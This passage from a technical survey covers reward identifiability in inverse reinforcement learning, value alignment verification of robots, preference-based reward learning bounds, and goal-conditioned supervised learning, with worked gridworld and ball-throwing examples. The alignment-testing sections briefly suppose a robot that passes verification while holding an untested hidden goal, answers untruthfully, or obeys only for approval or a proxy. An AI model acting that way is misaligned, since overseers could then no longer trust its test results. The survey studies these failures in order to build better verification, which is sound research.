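In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) let the observer change the rewards as well. A person has a private reward for each state, and each task adds a known reward to it. In every task, each state has one action that stays there and another that leads to a reference state, where the total reward is zero. If the person stays in a state, its private reward plus its task reward must be at least zero. The observer can therefore adjust the task rewards to run a binary search for the private rewards of all the states at once. The number of demonstrations needed to find them to within ε is proportional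 to log(1/ε) and doesn't grow with the number of states. Because the task rewards are in known units, this method also recovers the scale of the private rewards, leaving only an added constant unknown.

If someone else picks the tasks, they may pick the same one every time, which leaves the private reward ambiguous. But an assistant that has seen one demonstration of that task can copy it. Amin and colleagues used this idea to bound the number of mistakes the assistant makes, where a mistake means doing more than ε worse than the person would have. The assistant keeps an ellipsoid of candidate rewards and acts on the one at its centre. After each mistake, the person demonstrates the right behaviour, which rules out about half of the ellipsoid, and the assistant fits a new ellipsoid around what remains. With 10 unknown rewards, the new ellipsoid's volume is at least 4% smaller than the old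 one's. With d unknown rewards, the number of mistakes is at most proportional to d² log(d/ε), however many tasks follow and whoever chooses them. This guarantee requires the person to notice every mistake and always demonstrate optimally.

### Two agents with the same reward function

Rewards that attach only to states rule out most potential shaping in advance. Cao and colleagues allowed the reward to depend on the action too, and asked what an observer can learn from two maximum-causal-entropy agents that share a reward function but differ in their discount rates or transition probabilities. For each agent, as the previous section showed, the reward must equal

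R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ · expected value of V(s′),

where the observer knows everything on the right except the value function V. Since R is the same for both agents, the observer can set the two versions of the right-hand side equal. This gives one equation for each state and action, with two unknown values for each state.

The theorem of Cao and colleagues is that these equations determine the reward up to an added constant if the two environments are "value-distinguishing". This means that whenever two functions w and w̃ on states satisfy

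w(s) − γ · expected value of w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ · expected value of w̃(s′)

for every state and action, at least one of them is constant. Each expected value uses the transition probabilities of its own environment. In other words, apart from constants, no change to the reward counts as potential shaping in both environments.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, the test places the matrices I − γ₁T¹ₐ and I − γ₂T²ₐ side by side, where T¹ₐ and T²ₐ are the two environments' transition matrices, and then stacks the results for all the actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. In all 100 randomly generated problems with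 18 states and 5 actions, the matrix had the required rank of 35. In a 100-state gridworld, two different discount rates, or two different amounts of random slipping, were also enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

### The four cells at two discount rates

Suppose the coin stays in cell 4, and an observer watches two agents that are rewarded for getting it. The first is the maximum-causal-entropy agent from the previous section, with λ = 0.5 and a discount rate of 0.9. It goes right 93% of the time in cell 2 and 39% of the time in cell 3. The second is identical except that its discount rate is 0.5. It gains less from prolonging the episode, and goes right 75% of the time in cell 2 and 79% of the time in cell 3.

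Let v₂ and v₃ be the values of the middle cells to the first agent, and w₂ and w₃ their values to the second. Each of the four steps must have the same reward for both agents, which gives

- from 2 to 1: v₂ − w₂ = 0.655
- from 3 to 4: v₃ − w₃ = 0.348
- from 2 to 3: v₂ − 0.9v₃ − w₂ + 0.5w₃ = −0.107
- from 3 to 2: v₃ − 0.9v₂ − w₃ + 0.5w₂ = −0.522.

The numbers on the right come from the observed probabilities. The solution is unique if replacing them with zeros leaves zero as the only solution. With zeros on the right, the first two equations give v₂ = w₂ and v₃ = w₃, and the other two reduce to 0.4v₃ = 0 and 0.4v₂ = 0, so every unknown is zero. The original equations therefore have exactly one solution, with v₂ ≈ 1.36 and v₃ ≈ 1.47. Substituting these into the formula for R gives a reward of 1 for stepping onto the coin and 0 for every other step. With only one of the two agents, v₂ and v₃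 could have taken any values.

Here even the constant is known, because a bonus on every step would make both agents linger. This depends on the observer knowing that nothing of value follows the end of an episode. If the agent instead stayed in cells 1 and 4 forever and might keep earning some unknown reward there, the two discount rates would leave more than a constant undetermined, because the rank of Rolland and colleagues' matrix would be 6 rather than the required 7.

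### Transfer without identification

An observer can't identify some rewards, no matter how many agents they watch. Rolland and colleagues proved this for any environment with a variable, such as the weather, that changes independently of the agent and the rest of the state. An agent may receive reward for sunshine, but its choices never reveal this because they can't affect the weather.

That ignorance does no harm in environments where the agent still cannot control the weather. Rolland and colleagues found that every reward function that fits the observed agents gives the right policy in a new environment if and only if observing one more agent there would not narrow down the reward any further. They tested this in a 400-state gridworld where a random wind pushes the agent. Once they had observed four agents under four different wind patterns, observing more added no information. The recovered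 reward still differed from the true one, but it produced the optimal policy under a new wind pattern.

### Rewards that depend on the next state

Skalse and colleagues' theorem on S′-redistribution seems to rule out such transfer, because it implies that the inferred reward is unconstrained wherever the transition probabilities change.

On the slippery floor, let x be the reward for reaching the coin from cell 3 and y the reward for sliding back. Behaviour there depends only on the average, 0.8x + 0.2y, which is 0.8 for the true reward. If x is −10, setting y to 44 gives the same average, but on a dry floor that reward function heavily penalises reaching the coin. The general proof works in the same way. The reward for an action must satisfy one equation for the old transition probabilities and another for the new ones, and if the probabilities differ, some set of next-state rewards satisfies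 both.

This doesn't contradict Cao and colleagues, who assumed that an action earns the same reward in both environments. Their equations no longer hold if stepping right from cell 3 is worth 0.8x + 0.2y on one floor and x on the other. The data also differ, because the theorem of Skalse and colleagues concerns a learner who has seen only one set of transition probabilities. An observer who sees the same agent on both floors learns about x and 0.8x + 0.2y separately, and can reject the reward of 44 for sliding.

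After we watch the agent on both floors at a discount rate of 0.9, the only remaining ambiguity in its reward function is potential shaping. If rewards may depend on the next state, changing the transition probabilities can neither remove this ambiguity nor make it harmful. It would matter only if the discount rate changed, and we could remove it by also watching the agent on the dry floor at a discount rate of 0.5.

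### Environments that barely differ

The rank test requires only that two environments differ, even slightly. In the four cells, solving for v₂ and v₃ meant dividing by 0.4, the difference between the discount rates. With rates of 0.9 and 0.89, the observer would divide by 0.01, and any error in the estimated probabilities would distort v₂ and v₃ 40 times as much. Cao and colleagues warned about this sensitivity. Small errors in estimated transition probabilities can also make a matrix pass the test when the true matrix would fail.

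*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example where the rank test passes but the inferred reward is the exact opposite of the true one. There are two states, and the agent is rewarded for being in state 1. In the first environment, its actions don't affect which state it goes to, so it acts at random. In the second, one action in one state has a slight effect, of size β. The test passes for any β above zero, but when β is small, the second agent also acts almost at random, and a reward for avoiding state 1 explains both agents' behavior nearly as well as the true reward. A new agent trained on that reward, in an environment where its actions do matter, will try to stay out of state 1.

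Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call a reward ε-transferable to a set of environments if the policy that is optimal for it loses at most ε under the true reward in each of them. To measure how much two environments differ, they treat the shaping changes in each as a subspace and use the principal angles between the two subspaces. Adding a constant to the reward is a shaping change in every environment, so the subspaces always share that direction. If they also nearly coincide in another direction, finite data can hardly distinguish rewards that differ along it. They proved that a reward learned from two sufficiently different environments transfers to any transition probabilities, provided the observed agents are close enough to optimal under the learned reward. A reward learned from one environment transfers to small changes in that environment.

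### Choosing what to observe next

Demonstrations are usually harder to obtain than new environments. A robotics laboratory can easily change an object's weight, but it needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for choosing environments from a fixed list. The method first goes through each environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then always picks the environment where behaviour would be most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

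They proved that once this warm-up is over, the loss in the worst environment on the list falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The length of the list affects only the warm-up. An environment not on the list may have an extra loss that no number of demonstrations can remove, because it comes from parts of the reward that no environment on the list reveals. The proof assumes that the expert maximises a reward plus an entropy bonus of known weight, but a version with an added error term covers experts who fall short of this.

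In one experiment, the list held 10 random environments that differed to varying degrees. After 100 demonstrations, Villin and colleagues tested the inferred rewards in 1,000 new environments. The worst loss was 0.244 when all the demonstrations came from a single environment, 0.196 when the method took the environments in turn, 0.136 with active choice, and 0.126 with active choice and no warm-up. On a list of 100 mazes, active choice without a warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking turns did with 100. The warm-up, which the proof requires, thus made the method slower in practice. When all the environments on the list gave the same information about the reward, choosing between them made no difference.

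The method often picked unsolvable mazes. An expert that can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that it has no preference among the squares it can reach.

### Using the reward in a new environment

To use an inferred reward in a new environment, researchers usually estimate it first and then plan with it as if it were correct. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this carries any remaining error in the estimate directly into the planning. Their method solves the equations for the old and new environments together, which cancels the leading effect of that error but doesn't cancel errors in the estimated transition probabilities.

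They tested both methods in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions. With 2,500 expert episodes from the old environment and 25,000 ordinary ones from the new, the coupled method reduced the squared error in the estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7. The resulting treatment policy hardly improved, with regret falling from 0.171 to 0.168. The bound on regret is also weak for both methods. It shrinks with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

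The coupled method doesn't resolve the ambiguity of the reward, because Hao and colleagues select one reward function by assuming the average reward of a reference choice in each state. In the sepsis tests, the reference was giving no treatment. If the assumed averages are wrong, better statistics will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong reward.

Without such an assumption, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, suggest planning with the average of the reward functions that fit the observed behavior. Expected return is linear in the reward, so the policy that is best for the average reward also has the smallest average loss. The result depends on which rewards enter the average. A popular choice treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, but they show that this makes some policies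 more probable than others before anyone has observed the agent. They derive averages without that bias. Planning with the average is a sensible way to act under ambiguity, but the true reward may still be far from it.

### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

All of these methods assume that the agent's beliefs about its environment are correct and that the observer knows them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) drops this assumption. Its agent chooses whatever maximises expected utility according to an internal causal model. The observer can't see this model but does see the results of each decision, including the utility. The agent is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the training environment. Bellot et al. ask which decisions the observer can rule out in a different environment.

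In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B, and 40% of patients have a certain blood-pressure status. Among those patients, A helps half and B helps all. Doctors now want to use the AI on people who take a second drug that gives everyone this status. The training data still apply to the 40% who would have had it anyway, but they don't show how the other 60% would respond to either treatment once the drug had changed their blood pressure. The AI could believe that a treatment would help none of that 60%, all of them, or any share in between. It could therefore expect A to help between 20% and 80% of all patients, and B between 40% and 100%. These ranges overlap, and Bellot and colleagues gave two internal models that fit all the training data but lead to different treatment choices.

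They proved that an observer can rule out a decision exactly when the most optimistic estimate for it is lower than the most pessimistic estimate for some alternative. If A and B had the same success rates but more than two-thirds of patients had the status to begin with, the observer could be sure the AI would not choose A. Experience in several environments narrows the ranges, because the observer can use the tightest limit any of them provides.

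If the agent learns that some part of its environment has changed, and nobody specifies how, its past behaviour does not rule out any decision it might make next. Behaviour can also never show whether an agent believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a person's outcome would have been the same had they belonged to a different group. It does put some limits on how much harm the agent believes it causes.

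Bellot and colleagues also considered an agent that has learned a proxy for the utility the observer measures. Suppose that whenever the measured outcome is good, the proxy is good at least 90% of the time. The agent's expected advantage from choosing B over A could then be as low as −0.64, compared with −0.4 when it maximises the measured utility itself. If nothing connects the proxy to the measurement, the limit is −1, the lowest possible value. The 90% assumption alone can never rule out a decision, because the proxy could still be good every time the measured outcome is bad. The observer would also need to know how often that happens.

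## What does assuming a reward linear in known features make provable?

An observer who allows a separate reward for every state or step has a great many unknowns. Researchers often reduce the number by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features that they can list in advance. A feature is a number that describes a state, such as 1 if a car has just hit something and 0 otherwise. If φ(s) is the list of features of state s and w is a list of weights, the reward for entering s is

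R(s) = w · φ(s),

where the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The observer knows the features and has to find out only about the weights.

In the four-cell example, let the feature "coin" be 1 in the cell that holds the coin, and let "right end" be 1 in cell 4. Their weights are w₁ and w₂. An agent with weights (1, 0) wants the coin, and an agent with weights (0, 1) wants to reach cell 4 wherever the coin is.

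### Value as a dot product

A return is a sum of discounted rewards, so we can take the weights outside the sum:

expected value of [ w·φ(s₁) + γw·φ(s₂) + … ] = w · expected value of [ φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂) + … ].

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the expected value on the right the policy's feature expectations, written µ(π). µ(π) lists how much of each feature the policy collects on average, with later amounts discounted, and doesn't depend on the weights. The expected return is w · µ(π). The table gives µ for the four deterministic policies, with "coin" first and "right end" second.

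| Move in cell 2 | Move in cell 3 | µ with the coin in cell 4 | µ with the coin in cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | (0.95, 0.95) | (0, 0.95) |
| left | right | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| left | left | (0, 0) | (0.95, 0) |
| right | left | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

When the coin is in cell 4, the two numbers in each row are equal, so every return is a multiple of w₁ + w₂. An optimal agent goes right if this sum is positive, stays out of cell 4 if it is negative, and may do anything if it is zero. Its behaviour therefore shows only the sign of w₁ + w₂. A Boltzmann-rational agent with a known β would also reveal the size of the sum, but not how much of it comes from the coin and how much from the right end.

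### Matching an expert without finding the weights

Abbeel and Ng considered an apprentice that watches an expert and knows the features but not the weights. Suppose it finds a policy π whose feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, µ_E. Then for every w of length at most 1,

|w · µ(π) − w · µ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖µ(π) − µ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The left side is the difference between the expert's and the apprentice's returns. The first inequality holds because a dot product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths. The bound holds for all such weights, so the apprentice does almost as well as the expert without knowing what the expert wants.

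When the coin is in cell 4, an apprentice that always goes right exactly matches both an expert who wants the coin and an expert who wants to reach the right end. If the coin moves, the apprentice needs a new demonstration.

To find a matching policy, Abbeel and Ng first choose the reward weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. They then train a new policy on the reward those weights define, and repeat until the widest margin is at most ε. At that point, some mixture of the policies found, with one drawn at random at the start of each episode, is within ε of the expert. The weights only have to separate the expert from the policies found so far, so *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a commentary on the method, describes them as a classifier.

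Abbeel and Ng proved that with k features, this succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if the apprentice observes

2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

episodes. For two features, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 175,000 episodes. This is a worst-case figure. In a 128 by 128 gridworld with 64 features, a few demonstrations were enough to approach the expert's performance.

They also tried the method on a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the method reproduced all five. Two of the styles had the same collision score of 0.06, though in one the driver aimed at cars and in the other the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored them. The method gave collisions a weight of 0.108 for the first style and 0.009 for the second, which is a slight preference for collisions even though the driver didn't care about them. The weights mostly made intuitive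 sense, but the theory guarantees only the performance.

### Testing a robot's goal

Checking a goal can be easier than learning one. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) looked for a short list of questions that can verify any robot's alignment. They call a robot exactly aligned if, from every state, its policy earns the best possible return under the human's reward function R. It is ε-aligned if its return from every state is within ε of the best possible. Most of their results assume that R and the robot's own reward function R′ are linear in the same known features, and that the robot is rational, meaning that it only takes actions that are optimal under R′.

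An obvious test is to check whether the robot's weights make the human's best policy optimal. Brown and colleagues call the set of all weights that do so the consistent reward set. It contains every w that satisfies

w · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) ≥ 0

for each state s, each action a that is best for the human, and each alternative b. Here Φ(s, a) is the feature expectations from taking action a in state s and then following the human's policy. This is Ng and Russell's optimality condition, rewritten for weights.

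A robot can pass this test without having the human's goal. If the human wants the coin and it lies in cell 4, every inequality reduces to w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0. A robot with weights of zero passes, and so does one with weights (1, −1), for which the coin's reward exactly cancels the penalty for cell 4. Every policy is optimal for both robots, including "always right", so either might walk into cell 1.

Brown and colleagues remove these cases by requiring a strict inequality whenever action a is optimal for the human and action b is not. They call the resulting set the aligned reward polytope and prove that every rational robot with weights inside it is exactly aligned. Under such weights, no single change of action improves the human's policy, so that policy is also optimal for the robot. The values computed from Φ are therefore the robot's optimal values. These values rank every action that is suboptimal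 for the human strictly below the optimal ones, so no optimal policy of the robot takes such an action.

The polytope can exclude aligned robots. Suppose a human likes tea and coffee equally and prefers both to water. A robot that ranks tea first, water second and coffee last always brings tea, so it is aligned, but the polytope excludes it for ranking water above coffee.

### Adding a second layout

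With the coin in cell 4, the aligned weights are those with w₁ + w₂ > 0. A robot that cares only about the right end passes, as it should, because it does fetch the coin there. With the coin in cell 1, the human's best policy is to go left, and the strict inequalities are

- in cell 2: w₁ > 0.81w₁
- in cell 3: 0.9w₁ > w₂.

A robot is aligned in both layouts if its weights satisfy all the inequalities, which combine into

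−w₁ < w₂ < 0.9w₁.

The robot whose reward depends only on the right end now fails. The weight on cell 4 can still be positive or negative, as long as the weight on the coin is large enough. If we consider only the ratio and signs of the weights, the acceptable share of directions in the plane shrinks from one half to just under one quarter.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that unlimited feedback from one environment leaves the weights ambiguous if another environment has feature differences that no combination of differences in the first can reproduce. With the coin in cell 4, any two paths differ by the same amount in "coin" as in "right end", but moving the coin lets these amounts differ.

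In one experiment by Larian and colleagues, a teacher who knew the true weights chose which gridworld layouts to teach in. The teacher used 4 to 7 layouts on average, depending on the kind of feedback, and the learner then had zero regret in ten layouts not used for teaching. Spreading the same number of queries at random left substantially more regret. The most informative kind of feedback also depends on the number of queries allowed. With five queries, demonstrations narrowed the possible weights most, because each one implies many inequalities. With unlimited queries, comparisons did best, because they can rank any two paths, including two bad ones.

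### What to ask the robot

A tester doesn't have to read the robot's weights directly. Brown and colleagues proved that exact verification is possible with any of four kinds of question:

- The robot's weights. One question is enough, since the tester can put the answer into the inequalities.
- Its reward in particular states. With k features, at most k well-chosen states give equations that determine the weights as far as they matter.
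- Its optimal values. The tester subtracts the discounted value of the next state, as with a Q-table. This takes at most k(d + 1) questions, where d is the largest number of next states that one action can lead to.
- Its preferences between paths. Each answer gives one inequality.

In the four-cell example, two preference questions are enough to test whether the robot is aligned in both layouts. With the coin in cell 4, we ask whether the robot prefers the path to the coin or the path to cell 1. With the coin in cell 1, we ask whether a robot starting in cell 3 prefers two steps left to the coin or one step right. Choosing the coin both times implies w₁ + w₂ > 0 and 0.9w₁ > w₂, so any rational robot that gives these answers is aligned. This assumes the robot answers truthfully, using the same reward function that guides its actions.

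Brown and colleagues proved that no finite number of questions can verify exact alignment if the tester can only sample the robot's actions and can't assume that it is rational. A robot that acts randomly can happen to choose the best action every time it is tested. For example, one that picks the best action 99% of the time in some state has a 37% chance of passing 100 checks there. Exact verification becomes possible again if the tester can read the probability of every action in every state of a finite MDP.

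### Two environments for a whole family

A tester who controls the environment can verify much more. Amin and Singh's observer had to search for each state's value by varying the odds of a gamble between the best and worst states, but a tester who already knows the right values can skip that search. Brown and colleagues proved that two environments are enough to verify ε-alignment in all MDPs with the same states and rewards, whatever their actions and transitions. Their result doesn't require the reward to be linear in known features.

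The test uses the human's rewards, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and a tolerance of ε(1 − γ)/2. In the first environment, the gamble in each state leads to the best state with a probability equal to that state's reward minus the tolerance. In the second, the probability is the reward plus the tolerance. A robot with the human's rewards stays put everywhere in the first environment and gambles everywhere in the second. If ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the tolerance is 0.005, so for a state with a reward of 0.3, the probabilities are 0.295 and 0.305.

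A robot that passes the test has scaled rewards within the tolerance of the human's in every state. These errors change any policy's return by at most ε/2 over an episode. The robot might therefore overrate its own policy by up to ε/2 and underrate the best one by up to ε/2, so its policy's return can be at most ε below the best.

The result requires a tolerance that suits the highest discount rate in the family, because the tolerance depends on the discount rate. It also excludes a robot that is indifferent to everything, which might pass both tests by luck, because the proof divides by the range of the robot's rewards. Few testers could send a robot from any state to the best or worst state and then record its entire policy.

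### How the tests performed

Brown and colleagues first tried their tests in gridworlds. In one, the goal was worth 50, water −50 and ordinary cells −1. Two preference questions were enough to verify any rational robot there. One checked whether the robot would rather reach the goal than visit more ordinary cells, and the other whether it preferred ordinary cells to water.

They then generated random gridworlds of various sizes, each with 50 random reward functions for the robots. Asking the robots for their reward weights or preferences classified every robot correctly. They also tried three ways of choosing test states for robots that show only their actions. Using states along especially informative demonstrations gave nearly perfect accuracy, though a misaligned robot occasionally passed. Using states taken from the polytope's inequalities required fewer questions but passed more misaligned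 robots. The third method, which used states where the best action is much better than average, needed more questions as the grid grew, even when the number of reward features stayed the same.

In a driving simulator, the tester did not know the human's reward function and had to build the test from the human's preferences between pairs of trajectories. With a simulated human, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one of them kept only six of the 100 questions the human had answered. But a robot counted as aligned if it agreed with the simulated human on a much larger set of questions, drawn from more than 1,000, so the accuracy measures how well a short test predicts the result of a longer one.

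A pilot study with real preferences, supplied by the researchers themselves, reached 72%. They judged whether a reward function was aligned by looking at one optimal trajectory for it, and acknowledged that this could miss errors in states a reasonable driver seldom reaches.

### Learning weights from comparisons

Human judges also make mistakes. The usual way to allow for this is the Bradley–Terry model, in which a judge prefers option a to option b with probability

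1/(1 + e^(−(R(a) − R(b)))).

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved how accurately such data determine a linear reward. Let ŵ be the weights that make the n observed answers most likely, and let d be the number of features. With high probability, and leaving out a small correction,

average over the comparisons of [ (ŵ − w) · (φ(a) − φ(b)) ]² ≤ constant · d/n.

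The left side is the average squared error in the reward gaps between the options the judge compared. If those options never differ in some direction of feature space, an error in that direction adds nothing to the left side, so that error can be large no matter how much data there is.

Suppose the judge wants the coin, and the coin is in cell 4 in every comparison. The data then depend only on w₁ + w₂. A learner that chooses the smallest weights that fit will approach (0.5, 0.5), which predicts every comparison as well as the true weights (1, 0) do. If the coin moves to cell 1 and the learner starts in cell 3, it values the coin at 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the right end at 0.5, so it walks away from the coin.

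Rare comparisons improve the estimates only slowly. Suppose the coin is in cell 1 in 1% of 10,000 comparisons, and in those the judge compares a step onto the coin with a step into the empty right end. If w₁ + w₂ and w₁ − w₂ both have a true value of 1, their standard errors are about 0.02 and 0.23, respectively.

Planning can make such errors worse, because a planner chooses whatever has the highest estimated reward, and an estimate may be high by accident. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four actions in which an agent that uses the most likely weights loses at least 0.1 on average, however large the number of comparisons, n. They instead score each policy by the lowest return that any plausible weights would give it. The loss then falls in proportion to 1/√n, multiplied by a coefficient that measures how well the comparisons cover the features of the best policy, so good data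 is needed on the best policy but not on every bad one.

Other proofs assume there are no uncovered directions. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026), for example, assumes that the feature differences span the whole feature space. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) excludes any direction that leaves all the differences unchanged.

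A learner can also improve its coverage by collecting new comparisons as it trains. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies this for policies whose log-probabilities, relative to a fixed starting policy, are linear in known features. Let C measure how much more the features can vary under the target policy than under the policy that generates the options being compared. If all the options come from the starting policy, reaching an error of ε can take about C/ε² comparisons. If each new batch comes from the latest policy, it takes about the larger of B²/ε² and C · log(B/ε), where B limits the size of the weights. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, setting C = 1,000, B = 5 and ε = 0.01 gives 250,000 comparisons instead of 10 million.

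Kim and colleagues also designed a set of comparisons in advance to cover all the feature directions. Mixing these in removes the dependence on C and takes only two rounds of training. The final guarantee still measures error only in directions where the features vary under the target policy on the training prompts, so a feature that is constant there could have any weight.

### Who chooses the features?

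Brown and colleagues say their biggest assumption is that the robot and the tester share the same features. Suppose the robot also gives a weight of 5 to a third feature, a lamp that may light up in an end cell. If the lamp is off in both layouts, the robot can answer both preference questions correctly and truthfully. Later, when the coin is in cell 4 and the lamp is lit in cell 1, it walks to the lamp. A tester who doesn't know about this feature has no reason to ask about it.

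An apprentice can also fail when a feature is missing. Suppose the coin is in cell 1, and the apprentice can perceive "right end" but not "coin". The expert walks left and collects none of the "right end" feature. Moving back and forth between the middle cells forever also collects none of it, so an apprentice that does this matches the expert perfectly on the one feature it perceives but never gets the coin.

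Abbeel and Ng showed that if the known features miss at most r of the reward per step, matching the expert on those features adds at most 2r/(1 − γ) to the gap in total discounted reward, or 20r when γ is 0.9. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) defines a "teaching risk" that measures how badly a policy that looks optimal to the learner can do by the teacher's standards. If this risk is small, matching the features the learner sees still gives a nearly optimal policy, but calculating the risk requires the true reward function. When the learner has to estimate the features, errors in the model behind those estimates add to the total error, and the bound in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) includes a separate term for them.

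One of Brown and colleagues' three defences of assuming a linear reward is that features can be arbitrarily complex, and could even be the outputs of a deep neural network just before its final linear layer. This answers the worry that linear rewards are too simple. As Abbeel and Ng noted, any reward function is linear if every state and action has its own feature. But the assumption helps less as the features become less restricted. With a separate feature for every state, the tester has to ask about every state and learns nothing from the answers about new ones. A network's features may also have no meaning the tester recognises, and the proofs require the tester to know their values in every state.

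They next argue that robots can detect when their features fail to explain what a human does, and can ask what is missing. More recent work has made progress on a related problem, where the demonstrations leave the weight of a known feature unclear. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a simulated robot arm started with ten demonstrations that left the weights of one or two features unclear, such as the distance to a laptop. It identified the features whose weights were most likely to be unclear and asked for up to five more demonstrations about them, which improved the reward it learned. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to choose which preferences to ask about. Both methods start from a fixed list of features, so they can learn the weight of a listed feature that the data neglected, but they can't add a missing feature such as the lamp.

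Brown and colleagues suggest that a test could still be useful if its features only approximate the human's reward. Their evidence for this is the pilot study that reached 72%, since the exact proofs no longer apply when the features are approximate.

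## When does a goal-conditioned policy pursue the goal it is given?

The tests in the last section had to infer a robot's goal. A goal-conditioned policy receives its goal as an input along with the state, so an observer knows which goal to compare its behaviour with. In the four-cell example, the input could be "reach cell 4" or "reach cell 1". The policy matches a goal if, when given that goal, it succeeds about as often as any policy could. Testing this means comparing two probabilities of success, which doesn't require inferring a reward function.

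This kind of match doesn't show why the policy obeys. Suppose three agents always succeed by going right when told "reach cell 4" and left when told "reach cell 1". The first adopts the command as its own goal and plans a route. The second looks up the move in a table with two entries. The third wants only approval and expects to get it by obeying. If a coin always lay in the named cell, a fourth agent that ignored the command and pursued the coin as a proxy goal would also succeed.

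### Learning from relabelled behaviour

Upside-down reinforcement learning (UDRL) and goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL) train such policies without Q-values. They rely on supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce correct answers from examples. The environment doesn't reveal the correct actions, so these methods make their own examples:

1. Give the agent commands of the form "reach goal g in h steps" and record what it does.
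2. Cut the recordings into segments. Each one starts in some state s with some action a, and ends h steps later at some goal g′.
3. Discard the original command and relabel the segment, treating a as a correct answer to "from s, reach g′ in h steps".
4. Train a new policy to predict a from s, h and g′, then start again with that policy.

An agent that is told to reach cell 1 but ends up in cell 4 has still produced an example of how to reach cell 4. GCSL is the special case in which h is fixed.

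Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022), in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*, worked out what one round does when data are unlimited. By Bayes' rule,

new probability of a, given s, h and g ∝ (old probability of a in s, averaged over commands) × (probability of reaching g in h steps after a).

Suppose an agent throws a ball at two bins. An overarm throw lands in the red bin with probability 0.9 and an underarm throw with probability 0.6. Throws that miss the red bin land in the blue bin. The agent starts by choosing between the two throws at random, so out of 1,000 throws, 450 overarm and 300 underarm throws land in the red bin. Relabelling turns these 750 throws into examples of how to hit the red bin, and 60% of them are overarm. When told to hit the red bin, the new policy therefore throws overarm 60% of the time and underarm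 40% of the time. It succeeds with probability 0.78, whereas always throwing overarm would succeed with probability 0.9.

If overarm throws always hit the red bin and underarm throws never did, every example for "red" would be overarm, and the new policy would be exactly right after one round. Relabelling fits the policy to how often each action preceded success, so the policy always chooses the best action only if the others never succeed.

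### Why more rounds may not help

The formula averages the old policy over all commands, so the effect of further rounds depends on which commands the agent hears. If every command were "red", further rounds would fix the problem, because each would multiply the odds of throwing overarm by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. Suppose instead that the agent hears "red" and "blue" equally often. The underarm throw is better for blue, where it lands with probability 0.4, compared with 0.1 for the overarm throw. The table shows what happens if each round uses only fresh data.

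| Round | Overarm when told "red" | Underarm when told "blue" | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 60% | 80% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 50% | 86% | 0.55 |
| 3 | 42% | 89% | 0.55 |
| 10 | 13% | 98% | 0.52 |
| Best policy | 100% | 100% | 0.65 |

After the first round, the agent throws underarm 60% of the time overall, so the second round has more underarm throws to relabel, including many that happened to hit the red bin. The share of underarm throws keeps growing until the agent throws underarm whatever it is told. By then its average success is back to 0.50, the same as for random throws.

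Ghosh and colleagues, who introduced GCSL, proved that it optimises a lower bound on the agent's success, which raised hopes that it would always converge to the best policy. Štrupl and colleagues disproved this with an even simpler example. The agent starts in one of two states and takes a single step. One action keeps it there with probability α, and the other moves it to the second state with probability α. The agent is equally likely to be given either state as its goal. Even if it starts with the optimal policy, after one round of relabelling it takes the right action only with probability α, and further rounds don't change this. For α = 0.6, the agent's probability of success falls from 0.6 to 0.52.

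They also proved a more general result about states with one step left. If two goals have no best action in common in even one such state, and every action there has some chance of reaching each goal, the policies can't approach the optimum, however many rounds follow. This is because the old policy, averaged over commands, is the same for both goals. For the agent to throw overarm almost every time it hears "red", that average must already be almost all overarm throws, since underarm throws often hit the red bin too. The same average would also have to be almost all underarm throws for "blue", which is impossible.

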